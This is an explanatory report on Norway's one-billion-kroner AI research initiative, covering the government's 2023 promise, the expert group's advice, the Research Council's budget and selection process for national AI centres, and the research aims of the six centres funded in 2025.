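# Norway's one-billion-kroner AI research initiative and its national AI centres

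## The AI billion: what was promised, what it was for and where the money went

The AI billion (in Norwegian *KI-milliarden*) is the common name for the Norwegian government's promise, made on 7 September 2023, to spend at least one billion kroner (NOK) over five years on research on artificial intelligence and related digital technology. Research Professional News put the sum at almost €87 million. The Research Council of Norway distributes the money and spent most of it on six national research centres, the AI centres, which it chose in June 2025 and which run until 2030.

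The Research Council (Norges forskningsråd, or Forskningsrådet) is the state body that awards competitive research grants and advises the ministries on research policy. Its main board decides broadly how to use its money, and eleven portfolio boards under it each invest in one field. The main board gave the AI billion to the portfolio board for enabling technologies ("the portfolio board" for short), whose field includes computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

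### A promise in three tracks

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre argued that AI would change society in ways nobody controls, and that Norway needed research to keep the development in line with its own values. Sandra Borch, then minister of research and higher education, said Norway was among the world's most digitised countries but lacked the research and skills to use the new technology. The government divided the effort into three tracks, which Innovation News Network's *Artificial Intelligence research to increase in Norway with one billion kroner investment* describes in English. Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, the first memo from an expert group that advised the Research Council that autumn, gives more concrete examples.

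The track on societal consequences covers how AI and other digital technologies affect democracy, trust, ethics, the economy, legal certainty, privacy, teaching, art and culture. Researchers might study how AI influences elections and turnout, which jobs it creates and removes, or what happens to Norwegian and Sami language and culture when large models are trained on so little material from Norway.

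The technology track covers research on digital technology itself. Besides AI, the government listed digital security, next-generation information and communications technology, new sensors and quantum technology.

The remaining track, innovation, covers the use of AI. The expert group pointed to fish farming, shipping and process industry, where AI might cut energy use and pollution, and to the health service, which faces growing demand from an ageing population. The track also includes AI as a tool for other sciences, in the way that AlphaFold is used to predict the structure of proteins.

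### What the expert group advised

Tanja Storsul led the thirteen-member group. Two of its members, Arnoldo Frigessi and Signe Riemer-Sørensen, later led AI centres. While the group worked, the Research Council held three open meetings with about 200 participants and collected some 110 written submissions. Opinions on which track mattered most were fairly evenly divided, with slightly more support for societal consequences, according to *Milliardsatsing på kunstig intelligens*, an internal University of Bergen (UiB) memo dated 19 December 2023.

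In its memo of 15 November, the group interpreted "digital technologies" as AI and whatever relates to AI or makes it possible, and it excluded large language-model, data and computing infrastructure from its mandate. It named three themes that run through all the tracks. Trust meant trust in society as well as in the technology and the services people build with it. Responsibility covered safe and non-discriminatory systems and their sustainable use. Creativity meant original research and new ways of solving problems with AI.

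The group wanted the technology itself to change radically in four respects. Its starting point was that AI in 2023 was immature, opaque, often unable to generalise from one domain to another, and dependent on enormous amounts of curated data and energy.

Greater accuracy would come from better data and from combining machine learning with other knowledge, such as physics and mathematics. The group argued that every prediction or recommendation from an AI system is uncertain, because data are incomplete and noisy, models are inexact, and algorithms only approximate exact solutions. People who base decisions on such output therefore need to know how uncertain it is. Good methods should also reveal where the data disagree with established knowledge or with each other.

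The group paired explainability with responsibility, meaning that users and researchers should know what data and algorithms lie behind a system, what it is good for and where it works badly, and that the system should reflect Norwegian values. Sustainability meant getting roughly the same results from smaller models and less data, because the usual approach of building ever larger models uses so much energy.

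The group described its goals for 2030 as quite ambitious. It wanted other countries to recognise Norway as a driving force in selected areas of AI at Nordic and European level, and Norwegian researchers to help solve a "grand challenge" in science with AI. It also wanted more interdisciplinary projects, research results used in teaching, and concrete cases where AI had helped solve environmental problems. Few of these goals had numerical targets. It is much harder to judge whether Norway has become a "central AI nation" than to count interdisciplinary projects.

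The group also warned that the billion alone would be of limited help in meeting the challenges. Its 2030 goals assumed that the money would set a direction and attract more public and private funding.

### From separate calls to a few large centres

As late as December 2023, the Research Council was planning separate funding for each track rather than a national centre scheme. UiB's memo describes a plan for 2024 with about NOK 260 million for societal consequences, 200 million for early-stage technology and 260 million for innovation. Most of the innovation money would have topped up the Centres for Research-based Innovation (SFI), an older scheme based on work with companies and public users. Up to 100 million more would have gone to recruiting researchers in all three tracks, with at least 40 per cent of it for the social sciences and humanities.

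The plan did not last. UiB's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens* (2024) reports that on 20 December the expert group delivered a second report with several possible models, one of which was a set of centres. On 7 February 2024 the main board chose that model and decided to spend the billion mainly on thematic, "challenge-driven" centres. The next day, the Research Council's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024) announced four to six centres, each running for five years, within a limit of NOK 850 million. The rest could go to things like research schools, international cooperation and coordination. Gunnar Bovim, who chaired the board, took up the expert group's warning and said the billion had to be spent in a way that let it grow.

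With this decision the separate sums disappeared. No track had guaranteed money any longer; the centres had to cover all three between them.

### Build AI, or profit from it?

Two pairs of critics had meanwhile questioned the direction from opposite sides. Morten Irgens, a senior adviser at the university OsloMet, and Christen Krogh, its rector, welcomed any step that would raise national competence in AI. But in *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, they feared that the government might put too little weight on taking part in developing the technology, underestimate the complexity and cost, and work within a national AI strategy from January 2020 that in their view had already failed. The initiative also did not seem to them to be aimed squarely at AI.

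This view has considerable merit. If today's systems are as opaque and as short of Norwegian data as the expert group believed, a country that only studies their effects has to accept them as they are. On cost, one billion kroner over five years is NOK 200 million a year, and an even split would leave each of the three tracks with about 67 million a year.

Tor W. Andreassen, a professor of innovation at the Norwegian School of Economics, and Yngvar Ugland, who headed a technology laboratory at the bank DNB, considered the initiative from a business perspective. In *How to best spend one billion on AI*, Andreassen and Ugland (2023) asked whether Norway should research the development of AI or how companies can best benefit from it. They worried about "innovation myopia", in which managers use AI only to make the same goods more cheaply and then lose to rivals who create something new. They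 named Norwegian firms that had created something new, including Cognite, which makes digital models of industrial plants, and AutoStore, which makes warehouse systems.

The best argument for their position is that much of the economic gain from a general technology goes to those who use it well, and Norway has industries that could. Their examples, including AutoStore and the payment service Vipps, offer less support than they seem to, because they show that Norwegian firms can invent products but not what sort of AI research would help the next firm do so.

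The three-track design gives each pair part of what it wanted. Irgens and Krogh got a track for technology. Anne Kjersti Fahlvik, the Research Council director responsible for innovation and enabling technologies, told prospective applicants in *KI-milliarden* (2024) that this track would focus mainly on AI and that centres needed goals that would advance the research frontier. Quantum technology, one of the subjects that made the original announcement look diffuse, got its own funding of about NOK 70 million a year from 2025. The objection about cost still stands. Six centres sharing NOK 850 million would have had some 28 million a year each, and even after the later increase the average is only about 39 million.

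Andreassen and Ugland got an innovation track and a rule that research organisations could apply only together with companies or public bodies. UiB's presentation *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens (KI-milliarden)* (2024) similarly states that AI work in the business-oriented grant schemes consisted mostly of firms adopting AI, and that more of it should go into developing new things for international markets. It also gives the case for the track on societal consequences, which neither pair had made its main concern: such research had received little money before, from the EU or anyone else, and the Norwegian effort was fragmented.

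The design does not rank the tracks. Each centre could choose its main focus as long as it covered at least two of them, so the choice between building AI and using it fell to the people who selected the centres.

### The accounts

Of the original NOK 1 billion, the Research Council set aside 850 million for centres and spent 20 million on doctoral projects in companies in 2024. That left 130 million for recruitment, international cooperation and national coordination in 2025 and 2026, the amount given in Forskningsrådet's *Saksliste Møte PS-TEKNO 1/25* (2025), the papers for a portfolio board meeting in February 2025.

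The AI funding grew when the main board approved the 2025 research budget on 5 December 2024 and distributed the money it had available beyond zero growth (Forskningsrådet, *Norges forskningsråds styre, møte 6/2024*, 2024). The portfolio board received NOK 300 million of this for AI, on condition that it award the money within 2025. The minutes of its meeting on 7 February 2025 confirm the sum (Forskningsrådet, *Porteføljestyret for muliggjørende teknologier, møte 1/25*, 2025). At that meeting, the board put NOK 21 million into more doctoral projects in companies and NOK 5 million into a Nordic call, which left NOK 274 million.

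In June 2025 the six centres received about NOK 1,173 million in all. The smaller items appear in Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, and together they give this account:

| Item | NOK million |
|---|---|
| Government's promise, 2023 | 1,000 |
| Added by the Research Council's main board for 2025 | 300 |
| **Total available** | **1,300** |
| Six AI centres | 1,173 |
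| 25 industrial and 5 public-sector PhD projects | 62 |
| NordForsk call on responsible use of AI | 15 |
| Pilot project with South Korea | 1 |
| **Total of these items** | **1,251** |
| Remainder | 49 |

An industrial PhD is a doctoral project carried out by a company's employee at the company, and a public-sector PhD is the equivalent in a public body. The 62 million comes to roughly 2 million per project. NordForsk is the Nordic countries' joint research funder, and its call also includes the Baltic states.

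The planned 850 million and the 274 million left from the top-up add up to 1,124 million, 49 million less than the centres received. The difference most likely came from the 130 million reserve. Doctoral projects, the Nordic call and the Korean pilot took 32 million of that reserve, so it could cover the difference and leave another 49 million, the remainder shown in the table. This is a reconstruction from published sums, and the Research Council may have booked the money differently.

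Research schools, which give doctoral students from different universities shared courses and a network, have no line in the table because the Research Council gives no sum for them. It lists two, under a separate heading from the items it credits to the AI billion: the school of NORA, a consortium of Norwegian institutions for AI research, and NORA-HS, which deals with how AI affects the humanities and society. The NORA school was already running before the first grants. If the total of 1,300 million is right, the AI billion has at most 49 million left for schools, coordination and further international work.

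Sources disagree about the size of the initiative because they count different things. One billion is the promise, and Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*, which announced the six centres in June 2025, still used "at least 1 billion". The figure of 1.17 billion is the sum of the six grants. The highest figure comes from Fahlvik, who said in NTNU's *AI for Ocean and Health* that the billion "grew somewhat along the way" and that 1.3 billion went to six centres. The centres could have received at most 1.2 billion, because each grant was capped at 200 million, so she was most likely giving the whole pot, including the top-up. Centre budgets add to the confusion because they include money from other contributors. UiB, for example, reported a preliminary budget of 360 million for a centre with a grant of 200 million.

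### Was it an increase?

The government said it would *increase* research on AI by at least a billion. That claim holds up against what the Research Council already spent on AI. According to Fahlvik, this spending rose from about NOK 200 million in 2019 to 700 million in 2023. The AI billion would add another 200 million a year, according to UiB's memo, bringing it to 900 million. For 2025, the Research Council expected more than 600 active projects to use one billion, although this figure may cover more than the earlier ones because it comes from a database that includes EU-funded projects and robotics. The centres can account for little of that billion, since they started only in 2025. Other AI research evidently kept growing while the Research Council was preparing the centres, so there is no sign that they simply replaced it.

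Before the billion was promised, yearly spending had risen by 500 million kroner in four years, two and a half times the 200 million a year that the promise added. That 200 million is about 7 per cent of the total for all AI research in Norway, which Fahlvik put at 2.7 billion in 2021. Simula, a research institute that hosts one of the centres, called the investment historic and "without parallel". Pinar Heggernes, who chaired the portfolio board and was pro-rector at the University of Bergen, was less enthusiastic. In the university's report on its AI work in 2024, she wrote that 200 million a year was not an overly large investment compared with existing Norwegian funding and with what other countries spend, though it was a welcome beginning.

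The timing also slipped. At an open seminar in November 2023, Olaug Råd, a special adviser at the Research Council, gave the promised five years as 2024 to 2028 (Råd, 2023, *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet*). The centres run from 2025 to 2030, so some of the money will reach researchers after the promised period has ended.

It is much less clear whether the billion was new money for Norwegian research as a whole. The government said it would finance the effort within the framework of the Ministry of Education and Research, but did not specify in its announcement whether the ministry's budget would grow to make room for AI or AI would take a larger share of the same budget. The 300 million top-up came from funds that the Research Council's main board was free to direct and could have given to another field.

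Competition between fields is unlikely to ease. In its yearly letter of instructions to the Research Council, *Tildelingsbrev 2025 til Norges forskningsråd* (2024), the Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet) expected tighter budgets and asked for more advice on how to move money within them.

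## What counts as a national AI centre, and how six were chosen

An AI centre is a consortium that does research on artificial intelligence for five years with a grant of NOK 75 to 200 million from the Research Council of Norway. The conditions are in the council's call for applications, *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* (2024). The research must aim to go beyond existing knowledge in the field, and the results must be useful to organisations and fields beyond those taking part. A consortium that only wanted to speed up X-ray reading at its own hospitals would not qualify.

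Besides working in at least two of the three tracks, a centre may study other digital technology, such as digital security, but only where the link to AI is clear.

The host must be an approved Norwegian research organisation, and it applies on behalf of all the partners. Several other Norwegian research organisations must join it, and together they must cover both technology and social science or the humanities. The centre also needs several Norwegian user partners (companies, public bodies or associations that are not research organisations) to keep the work tied to real problems. It must also have a binding agreement with at least one research group abroad, which might provide for visiting researchers or 20 per cent positions in Norway.

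"Several" can cover very different numbers of partners. The Research Council of Norway lists six user partners for the centre at Simula and 52 for one of the centres at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim.

No partner may control another or also be a subcontractor. A director runs the centre under a board that represents the partners, and the board's chair must come from one of them.

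### Who gets paid

The grant covers actual costs, and the Research Council pays in arrears. How much a partner can get depends on its type of organisation, because the EU's state aid rules, which Norway follows through the EEA Agreement, limit what a state may give to businesses.

A small or medium-sized company with costs of NOK 4 million can get at most half of that, NOK 2 million, from the Research Council. A large company with the same costs gets nothing. A public body such as a municipality can get up to the full NOK 4 million, unless it is acting as a business, in which case the company rules apply. Research organisations may add their own money but do not have to. The Research Council may also pay for foreign research organisations, but not for other foreign partners.

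A further limit for small firms is that the money can fund basic or industrial research but not experimental development, in which a firm turns findings into new products. The host must also sign a collaboration agreement with all the partners, partly to stop companies from getting a subsidy through the universities that they could not get directly.

These terms are somewhat milder than the ones Fahlvik outlined in April 2024. She said then that cash contributions would be expected and own funding required, and the Research Council was still considering whether small firms and public bodies needed support at all. In the final call, only user partners whose costs the grant does not fully cover have to contribute their own money. A large company still pays to take part, and in return it gets influence on the research and early access to the researchers.

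### From 122 outlines to 50 applications

The selection began with a compulsory outline of at most five pages, due on 7 June 2024. The Research Council of Norway's *Mal for skisser til sentre for kunstig intelligens, 2024* (2024) also allowed companies and public bodies to submit outlines, although only research organisations could apply later. The Research Council published the title, participants and summary of every outline so that groups with similar ideas could find each other and combine their outlines into one application.

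The Research Council of Norway received 122 proposals. Most came from the large universities and the technical-industrial institutes, according to its *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024). About 30 per cent started from technology and 20 per cent from societal consequences.

Some outlines were hardly plans for a national centre. Origo, a digital unit in the City of Oslo, wanted a team to help its own 13 product teams use AI, according to its summary in the Research Council of Norway's *KI-senterskisser*. Its budget was about NOK 21 million over five years, less than a third of the smallest possible grant. In *Status, and the way forward for the AI research- and innovation investments*, Råd (2024) noted that many outlines proposed new applications of AI but often lacked enough AI research to justify a centre of their own. She suggested they could serve as cases within other centres.

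Under the call, any approved research organisation could submit a full proposal as long as it built on a submitted outline, so the drop from 122 groups to 50 came from groups that merged or gave up. The University of Bergen's *Three Infomedia initiatives in the final for national AI center* incorrectly reports that the Research Council invited 50 of the groups to submit full proposals.

By the deadline on 15 January 2025, the Research Council had received 50 applications involving more than 600 organisations. The applicants requested NOK 8.85 billion in total, an average of NOK 177 million per application, so most evidently aimed for the upper end of the range.

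### How the marks worked

Experts from outside Norway marked the applications on a scale up to 7. The Research Council of Norway's *Fageksperter brukt i 2025 til utlysningen Forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens (KI-senter)* lists 43 of them, including seven each from Sweden, Denmark and England. The experts gave separate marks for research quality, impact and implementation. Impact included the value of the results to science, business and the public sector, and plans for sharing them. Implementation covered the leader, the partners and the organisation of the work.

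A mark of 4 or lower on any of the three criteria meant rejection. The portfolio board rejected 31 applications on this ground on 4 April 2025 (Research Council of Norway's *Porteføljestyret for muliggjørende teknologier, møte 3/25* (2025)). The Research Council's staff had given each of the remaining 19 at least 5 for relevance to the call. The call allowed up to 20 interviews, so all 19 could be interviewed.

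The experts could still change their marks after the interviews. Each application then got a main mark, the average of its four marks rounded to the nearest whole number. Only applications with a main mark of 6 or 7 could receive funding. An application with one 5 and three 6s, for example, would qualify because its average of 5.75 rounds to 6.

This was a stricter requirement than the board had used elsewhere. For collaborative projects in biotechnology and nanotechnology in 2024, a main mark of 5 was enough to stay in the competition, and a single 4 did not mean rejection (Research Council of Norway's *Porteføljestyret for muliggjørende teknologier, møte 4/2024* (2024)). The call for AI centres set the higher threshold, which Research Council of Norway's *Saksliste Møte PS-TEKNO 2/25* (2025) cites as the reason for rejecting every application below 6 without further discussion. All applications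 in the last round therefore had a mark of at least 6, but marks no longer decided their order.

Six of the 50 applications, or 12 per cent, were funded, and they received about 13 per cent of the money that applicants had requested. Slightly less than a third of the finalists succeeded. Six out of 122 outlines would be 5 per cent, but this is not a real success rate, because outlines could merge and some of the organisations behind them were not eligible to apply.

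### When the mix of centres outweighed the marks

In the last round the board had to put together a set of centres. It used four portfolio criteria, which apply to the centres as a group:

- The effort in each of the three tracks should be significant.
- The centres should cover a good breadth of AI and complement each other in topics and applications.
- They should complement and develop the research centres with a lot of AI research that the Research Council already funded.
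- They should bring more money into Norwegian AI research, through the partners' own work, cash or concrete plans for further funding.

Suppose two applications about AI in schools had average marks of 6.5 and 6.25, and one about robots had 6.0. If there were money for two centres, ranking by marks alone would select both school applications. Under the portfolio criteria, the board could choose the better school application and the robot one, because a second school centre would add less to the portfolio.

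In April 2024, Fahlvik had presented the criteria as a way to prioritise between otherwise equally good applications. The procedure that the board adopted on 11 March 2025 gave them more weight. According to the Research Council of Norway's *Porteføljestyret for muliggjørende teknologier, møte 2/25* (2025), the portfolio criteria came first, and the average mark was only to separate applications that met them equally well. The staff's draft did not include this tie-breaker. Fahlvik's description and the board's procedure agree only if all applications that meet the minimum mark count as equally good, which is doubtful when 5.75 and 7.0 both meet it.

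There is still a good case for choosing this way. An average of four whole-number marks changes in steps of a quarter of a point, which is a coarse basis for a decision worth 200 million kroner, and Norway has too few AI researchers to justify several centres on the same subject. But an applicant's chances depended partly on who else applied, and phrases like "good breadth" left the board a lot of discretion. The published results table lists the winners and their grants but no marks, so it does not show whether the criteria put any application ahead of one with better marks.

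The budget also affected the mix of centres. Five of the six grants are within NOK 40,000 of the NOK 200 million cap, and the sixth, for the centre on AI and creativity, is NOK 173 million. The original limit of NOK 850 million would have paid for four grants at the cap. Without the later top-up, the board would have had to fund fewer centres or cut their budgets substantially.

### Board members who stepped aside

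The applications involved most Norwegian research institutions, along with many companies and public bodies, so the Research Council expected most members of the portfolio board to have a conflict of interest. UiB alone was host or partner in 11 of the 19 finalists, according to Stenvoll (2025), in *UiB AI Årsrapport 2024, og om status for KI-sentre*. Because of the expected conflicts, the board settled the procedure in March, before it had the assessment results.

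According to the Research Council of Norway's *Saksliste Møte PS-TEKNO 3/25* (2025), board members with a conflict of interest in one finalist's application could not take part in decisions on the others, because the finalists were competing directly with each other. The one exception was that these members could stay while the board rejected applications as a group, because those rejections were based only on marks.

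Nine of the twelve members attended the meeting on 4 April. Seven of them, including the chair, Heggernes of UiB, had conflicts of interest and left after the block rejections, before the others decided the interview list. Kristin Hollung took over as chair, and Helge Myklebust was the only other regular member left. Fahlvik had appointed six substitutes from other portfolio boards, which brought the group to eight, two more than the minimum. They sent all 19 applications on to interviews. The impartiality requirement also applied to the choice of winners in June.

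All seven had taken part when the board adopted the portfolio criteria in June 2024. The board voted before the staff told it how many outlines had arrived and what they were about.

It is not unusual for so many members to step aside. Six members of the portfolio board for energy and transport withdrew because of conflicts of interest when the board awarded NOK 100 million to a Norwegian Maritime AI Centre at NTNU, according to the minutes reproduced by Research Council of Norway (2025). That centre came out of a separate call and is not one of the six centres discussed here.

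Two members of the expert group went on to lead winning centres. Frigessi heads the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI at the University of Oslo (UiO). Riemer-Sørensen, of the research institute SINTEF, leads the Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions together with Sebastien Gros of NTNU. Neither is on the list of experts who marked the applications.

### Subjects that did not get a centre

The 44 unsuccessful applications covered much that the winners cover only in part or not at all. The Research Council of Norway lists the titles in *50 søknader om å bli nasjonalt senter på kunstig intelligens*. Three of the unsuccessful applications had the consequences of AI for society as their main subject, including "AI RISK: Center for the Analysis and Mitigation of Societal Risks from AI". Because none of the three was chosen, the track on societal consequences depends on work inside centres with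 other main subjects. Simula's centre studies risk, but the Research Council describes this as the risk and robustness of AI models, which is narrower than the risks to society as a whole.

Two proposals for security centres also failed to win grants, although the call named digital security as one of the things the centres should emphasise. One was for an AI Research Centre for National Security and the other for a Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety. An outline from Simula with nearly the same title as the second had brought together SINTEF, NTNU, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the National Security Authority and the telecoms company Telenor, among others. The proposed centre was to study how AI helps attackers, how it can protect digital systems and how secure the AI models themselves are. No funded centre has security as its main subject, though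 the centre for embodied AI will apply its robots in defence, among other fields.

The Norwegian Center for Language Modeling, which UiO coordinated, was also unsuccessful. It apparently reached the interviews, since the University of Bergen's news story about the finalists mentions it. Applications on foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and on general-purpose AI failed too. The gap is notable because the expert group was concerned about Norwegian and Sami in large models.

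No centre is dedicated to health, but health research can get a share of the money through two of them, in competition with energy, transport and many other fields. The centre for trustworthy AI has a regional health authority and the public health institute among its partners, and the centre on decisions has several hospitals. At a meeting on 25 June 2025, the steering group of the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research (2025) discussed funding for research on digital health services and used the AI billion as an example, because no health centre had received a grant.

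The University of Bergen's *Four UiB candidates shortlisted in the AI centre competition* describes two finalists that later lost. Insight would have developed AI to help local authorities, journalists and citizens use public data, and RAISE-UP would have combined climate models with machine learning to improve forecasts of extreme weather. UiB's department of informatics, whose own application also failed, encouraged its staff to keep exploring the ideas and the collaborations (University of Bergen's *Newsletter* (2025)).

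### Where the six centres are

All the grants went to four hosts in Norway's three largest cities. These hosts had submitted 22 of the 50 applications and had 11 of the 19 finalists. The table shows the hosts that submitted more than one application and for which Stenvoll gives a total.

| Host | Applications | Interviewed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTNU | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| UiB | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| UiO | 5 | 3 | 2 |
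| Simula | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| SINTEF | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| University of Agder | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| NORCE | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OsloMet | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| University of Tromsø (UiT) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Six other hosts, including Oslo University Hospital and the Institute for Social Research, had one finalist each and won nothing. UiB did best in the first round, but only one of its four finalists won, while both of NTNU's did. This difference is weak evidence of which university has the better AI research, because the numbers are small and the board wanted a balanced set.

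The centres also involve more institutions than the list of hosts shows. UiB's centre has a co-leader at NTNU, and SINTEF takes part in five of the six. UiT hosts none of the centres but is a research partner in four: the ones on trustworthy AI, on creativity and on embodied AI, and the one at Simula.

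## The six centres and what each one studies

These are the six centres:

| Centre | Host | Leaders | Grant (NOK million) | Main tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | UiO | Arnoldo Frigessi | 200 | Technology, societal consequences |
| SURE-AI, the Norwegian Centre for Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI | Simula | Baltasar Beferull-Lozano | 200 | All three, mostly technology |
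| AID, the Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions | NTNU | Sebastien Gros (NTNU), Signe Riemer-Sørensen (SINTEF) | 200 | Technology, innovation |
| NCEI, the Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | NTNU | Kostas Alexis | 200 | Technology, innovation |
| AI LEARN, the AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | UiB | Barbara Wasson (UiB), Michalis Giannakos (NTNU) | 200 | Societal consequences, innovation |
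| MishMash, the Centre for AI and Creativity | UiO | Alexander Refsum Jensenius | 173.2 | Societal consequences, innovation |

The last column is an inference from descriptions of the centres' work. Mari Sundli Tveit, chief executive of the Research Council of Norway, said only that the centres together help to cover the three tracks. In its report for 2025, included in the Research Council's *Saksliste Møte PS-TEKNO 2/26* (2026), the portfolio board was pleased with the range of subjects and wanted more social science and humanities across everything it funds.

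### TRUST

Researchers at TRUST study how to make AI more accurate, interpretable, inclusive and fair. Policy, health and justice are important areas of use. The Norwegian Computing Center describes trustworthy AI as "understandable, responsible and safe to use" in *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*. This research institute for statistics and machine learning leads the consortium with UiO and SINTEF, according to the foreign policy institute NUPI.

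That definition could cover almost any good quality in software. The centre's 14 research areas are more specific, and one of them is uncertainty analysis. A system with measured uncertainty estimates how far off each of its predictions may be. The geotechnical institute NGI, for example, wants to use AI from the centre on natural hazards and construction problems (*We're happy to be one of the research partners*, 2025). Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of a landslide on a slope at 5 per cent. A municipality can plan with that figure if the plausible range is 4 to 6 per cent, but if the range is 1 to 30 per cent, someone should take more measurements before anyone builds there.

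Legal researchers in the centre study how uncertainty affects who is responsible when a prediction turns out wrong, according to the University of Bergen's *Participating in the AI Centre TRUST*. They also look for ways to prove that an AI system caused a harm, since correlation is not enough for liability. Anne Marie Frøseth co-leads a research area on harm from unintended interactions between AI systems. If two companies' systems each work as intended but do damage together, it is hard to identify the cause and apply the ordinary rules, so her group will propose new ways to divide the liability.

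TRUST has 80 partners, including the Tax Administration, the courts administration and Equinor. Users and citizens are to help test the solutions and judge how reliable they are.

### SURE-AI

More than 60 per cent of the people in SURE-AI are mathematicians. They start from three problems described in Simula's *SURE-AI*: excessive resource use, a lack of transparency, and risks from unpredictable behaviour.

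The resource problem arises because developers have to tune an enormous number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers therefore look for smaller models and better ways to train them. To improve transparency, they want to work out mathematically what a method can guarantee and what no one can learn from it.

Developers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. If one model loses 2 kroner on every decision, and another loses 1 krone on 95 decisions out of 100 and 20 kroner on the other five, ordinary training would favour the second because its average loss is lower, at 1.95 kroner. But in the worst 5 per cent of cases, the second model loses 20 kroner and the first only 2. *Risk-averse* training gives such rare, large losses more weight. Banks do this in risk management with measures such as the average loss in the worst cases, and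 SURE-AI wants to build tools of this kind into the training itself.

Robustness means that a model keeps working when the data are noisy or conditions change. The centre wants methods that can learn from changing or limited data in financial markets and environmental monitoring. Its most ambitious aim, described in Simula's *SURE-AI*, is to make safety, fairness and sustainability "proven properties" of AI. A proof would be better than a promise, but it would hold only under its assumptions and for the chosen definition of the property. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and a model often cannot meet all of them at once. Choosing between them is a social decision, which is a good reason for the centre to include economists and social scientists as researchers.

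Norges Bank and the energy analysis firm Rystad Energy have been partners from the start. By the opening in December 2025, the grocery chain REMA 1000, Telenor, Norsk Hydro and the Tax Administration had also joined, according to SimulaMet's *The opening of Norway's new centre for sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI*. That brought the number of partner institutions to 19.

### AID

AID researchers develop AI that helps people make decisions about physical processes, or makes the decisions itself. The basic method combines sensor data with knowledge of the process. SINTEF calls such combinations of domain knowledge and machine learning *hybrid AI*. The model does not have to learn what engineers already know, and that knowledge can make up for poor data.

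Snow clearing is one of the centre's examples. A road authority has to decide where to send a plough first, and the decision affects what it can do an hour later. *AI in Decision Making at NTNU* (2026), from ECMI, a European network for industrial mathematics, describes how reinforcement learning fits such problems. A program tries many sequences of decisions and learns which ones give the best result over time, even if a particular step gives a poor result. But a program trained only on data may find a plan that no plough could carry out, so the researchers want to build physical laws and engineering limits into the method.

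In SINTEF's *Forget ChatGPT*, Riemer-Sørensen argues for many small models, each with its own task, over a single model for everything. Some of them would determine whether another model is also required. In her example, patients now take insulin based on measurements of their bodies, but the right dose also depends on what they are about to do, which a model of the patient could take into account. Managing solar power on an overloaded grid similarly involves predicting what will happen and then choosing how to respond.

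People now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks, and researchers at NCEI are working on agentic AI that turns a complex task into commands for a robot. The article's claim that language models only talk and never make decisions is therefore out of date. Small models are still a sensible choice for AID because power grids and smelters have known physics, plenty of sensor data and little use for general conversation.

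Some partners want algorithms to give only a recommendation or an alert, while others want them to make the decision alone. The user partners include the Public Roads Administration, the grid operator Statnett and St. Olavs Hospital. AID will also draw on DIG, a research centre at the Norwegian School of Economics, for its knowledge of AI as a management problem, according to Kragh's *«AI for decisions»-centre working with DIG* (2026).

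### Three similar names

TRUST, SURE-AI and AID all promise AI that people can rely on, and several partners belong to more than one centre. Norsk Hydro companies are in all three. The differences between the centres are clearest if we imagine all three working on the same electricity demand forecast.

TRUST would study whether the operator understands the forecast, whether its errors harm some customers more than others, and who pays if it causes a blackout. SURE-AI would try to make the algorithm use less energy in training and to limit its worst errors, if possible with a proof. AID would connect the forecast to sensors and a physical model of the grid, then work out which power lines or batteries to use.

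The methods overlap. AID's original outline, summarised in NTNU's *AID*, also included plans for risk-aware methods and measures of uncertainty, which would fit either of the other two centres just as well. Beferull-Lozano leads SURE-AI and takes part in AID, so those two at least have a direct link. In May 2026 the Research Council invited bids to run a meeting place for the whole AI initiative, having set aside NOK 12 million for the meeting place.

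### Embodied AI

NCEI studies *embodied AI*, which is AI in a physical body, usually a robot. Its researchers want robots to move and work on their own in places such as the deep sea and the Arctic. They want to design the body and the intelligence together, rather than put a program into a finished machine.

Its main question is how to transfer control from one robot body to another. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. A drone's policy usually won't work in an underwater vehicle, because the vehicle has different sensors and motors and moves through water. NTNU's *Research and innovation* describes a plan for common navigation policies that engineers can adapt to flying, walking, floating and diving robots. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment leads this part and will use "world foundation models", large models trained to predict how a physical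 scene changes.

UiO leads the work on robot bodies. An evolutionary algorithm generates designs, tests how well a policy controls each one, and bases new designs on the best ones. Much of the training happens in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without damage. To make the simulations more realistic, NTNU is adding complicated air and water currents to software from Nvidia. Skills learned in simulation often work less well in the real world, so the field tests that OsloMet coordinates may be the most important check on the programme.

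One doctoral project aims to develop underwater robots that can turn valves and pick up objects from the sea floor fully autonomously, according to KDPhD's *PhD candidate in learning-based control for autonomous underwater manipulation*. In *Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI*, NTNU promises robots that "support rather than replace human labor". That promise will be difficult to keep here, since a robot that can repair an installation alone does the work of a diver or remote operator. The partners include the Joint Rescue Coordination Centre and the company Maritime Robotics.

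### AI LEARN

AI LEARN's central question is how people learn, work, create and lead together with AI. *Hybrid intelligence* is a combination of human and machine in which each learns from the other and they get better results together than separately. The hybrid AI at AID is a separate concept that combines data with physical knowledge.

Under this definition, a pupil and an AI that together get 75 per cent of the answers right have not achieved hybrid intelligence if the AI alone gets 80 per cent, even if the AI has helped a pupil who alone gets 60 per cent. The pupil may also do worse than before once the AI is taken away. The University of Bergen lists weakened expertise among the risks the centre must deal with, so the centre's studies will need to test people both with and without the AI.

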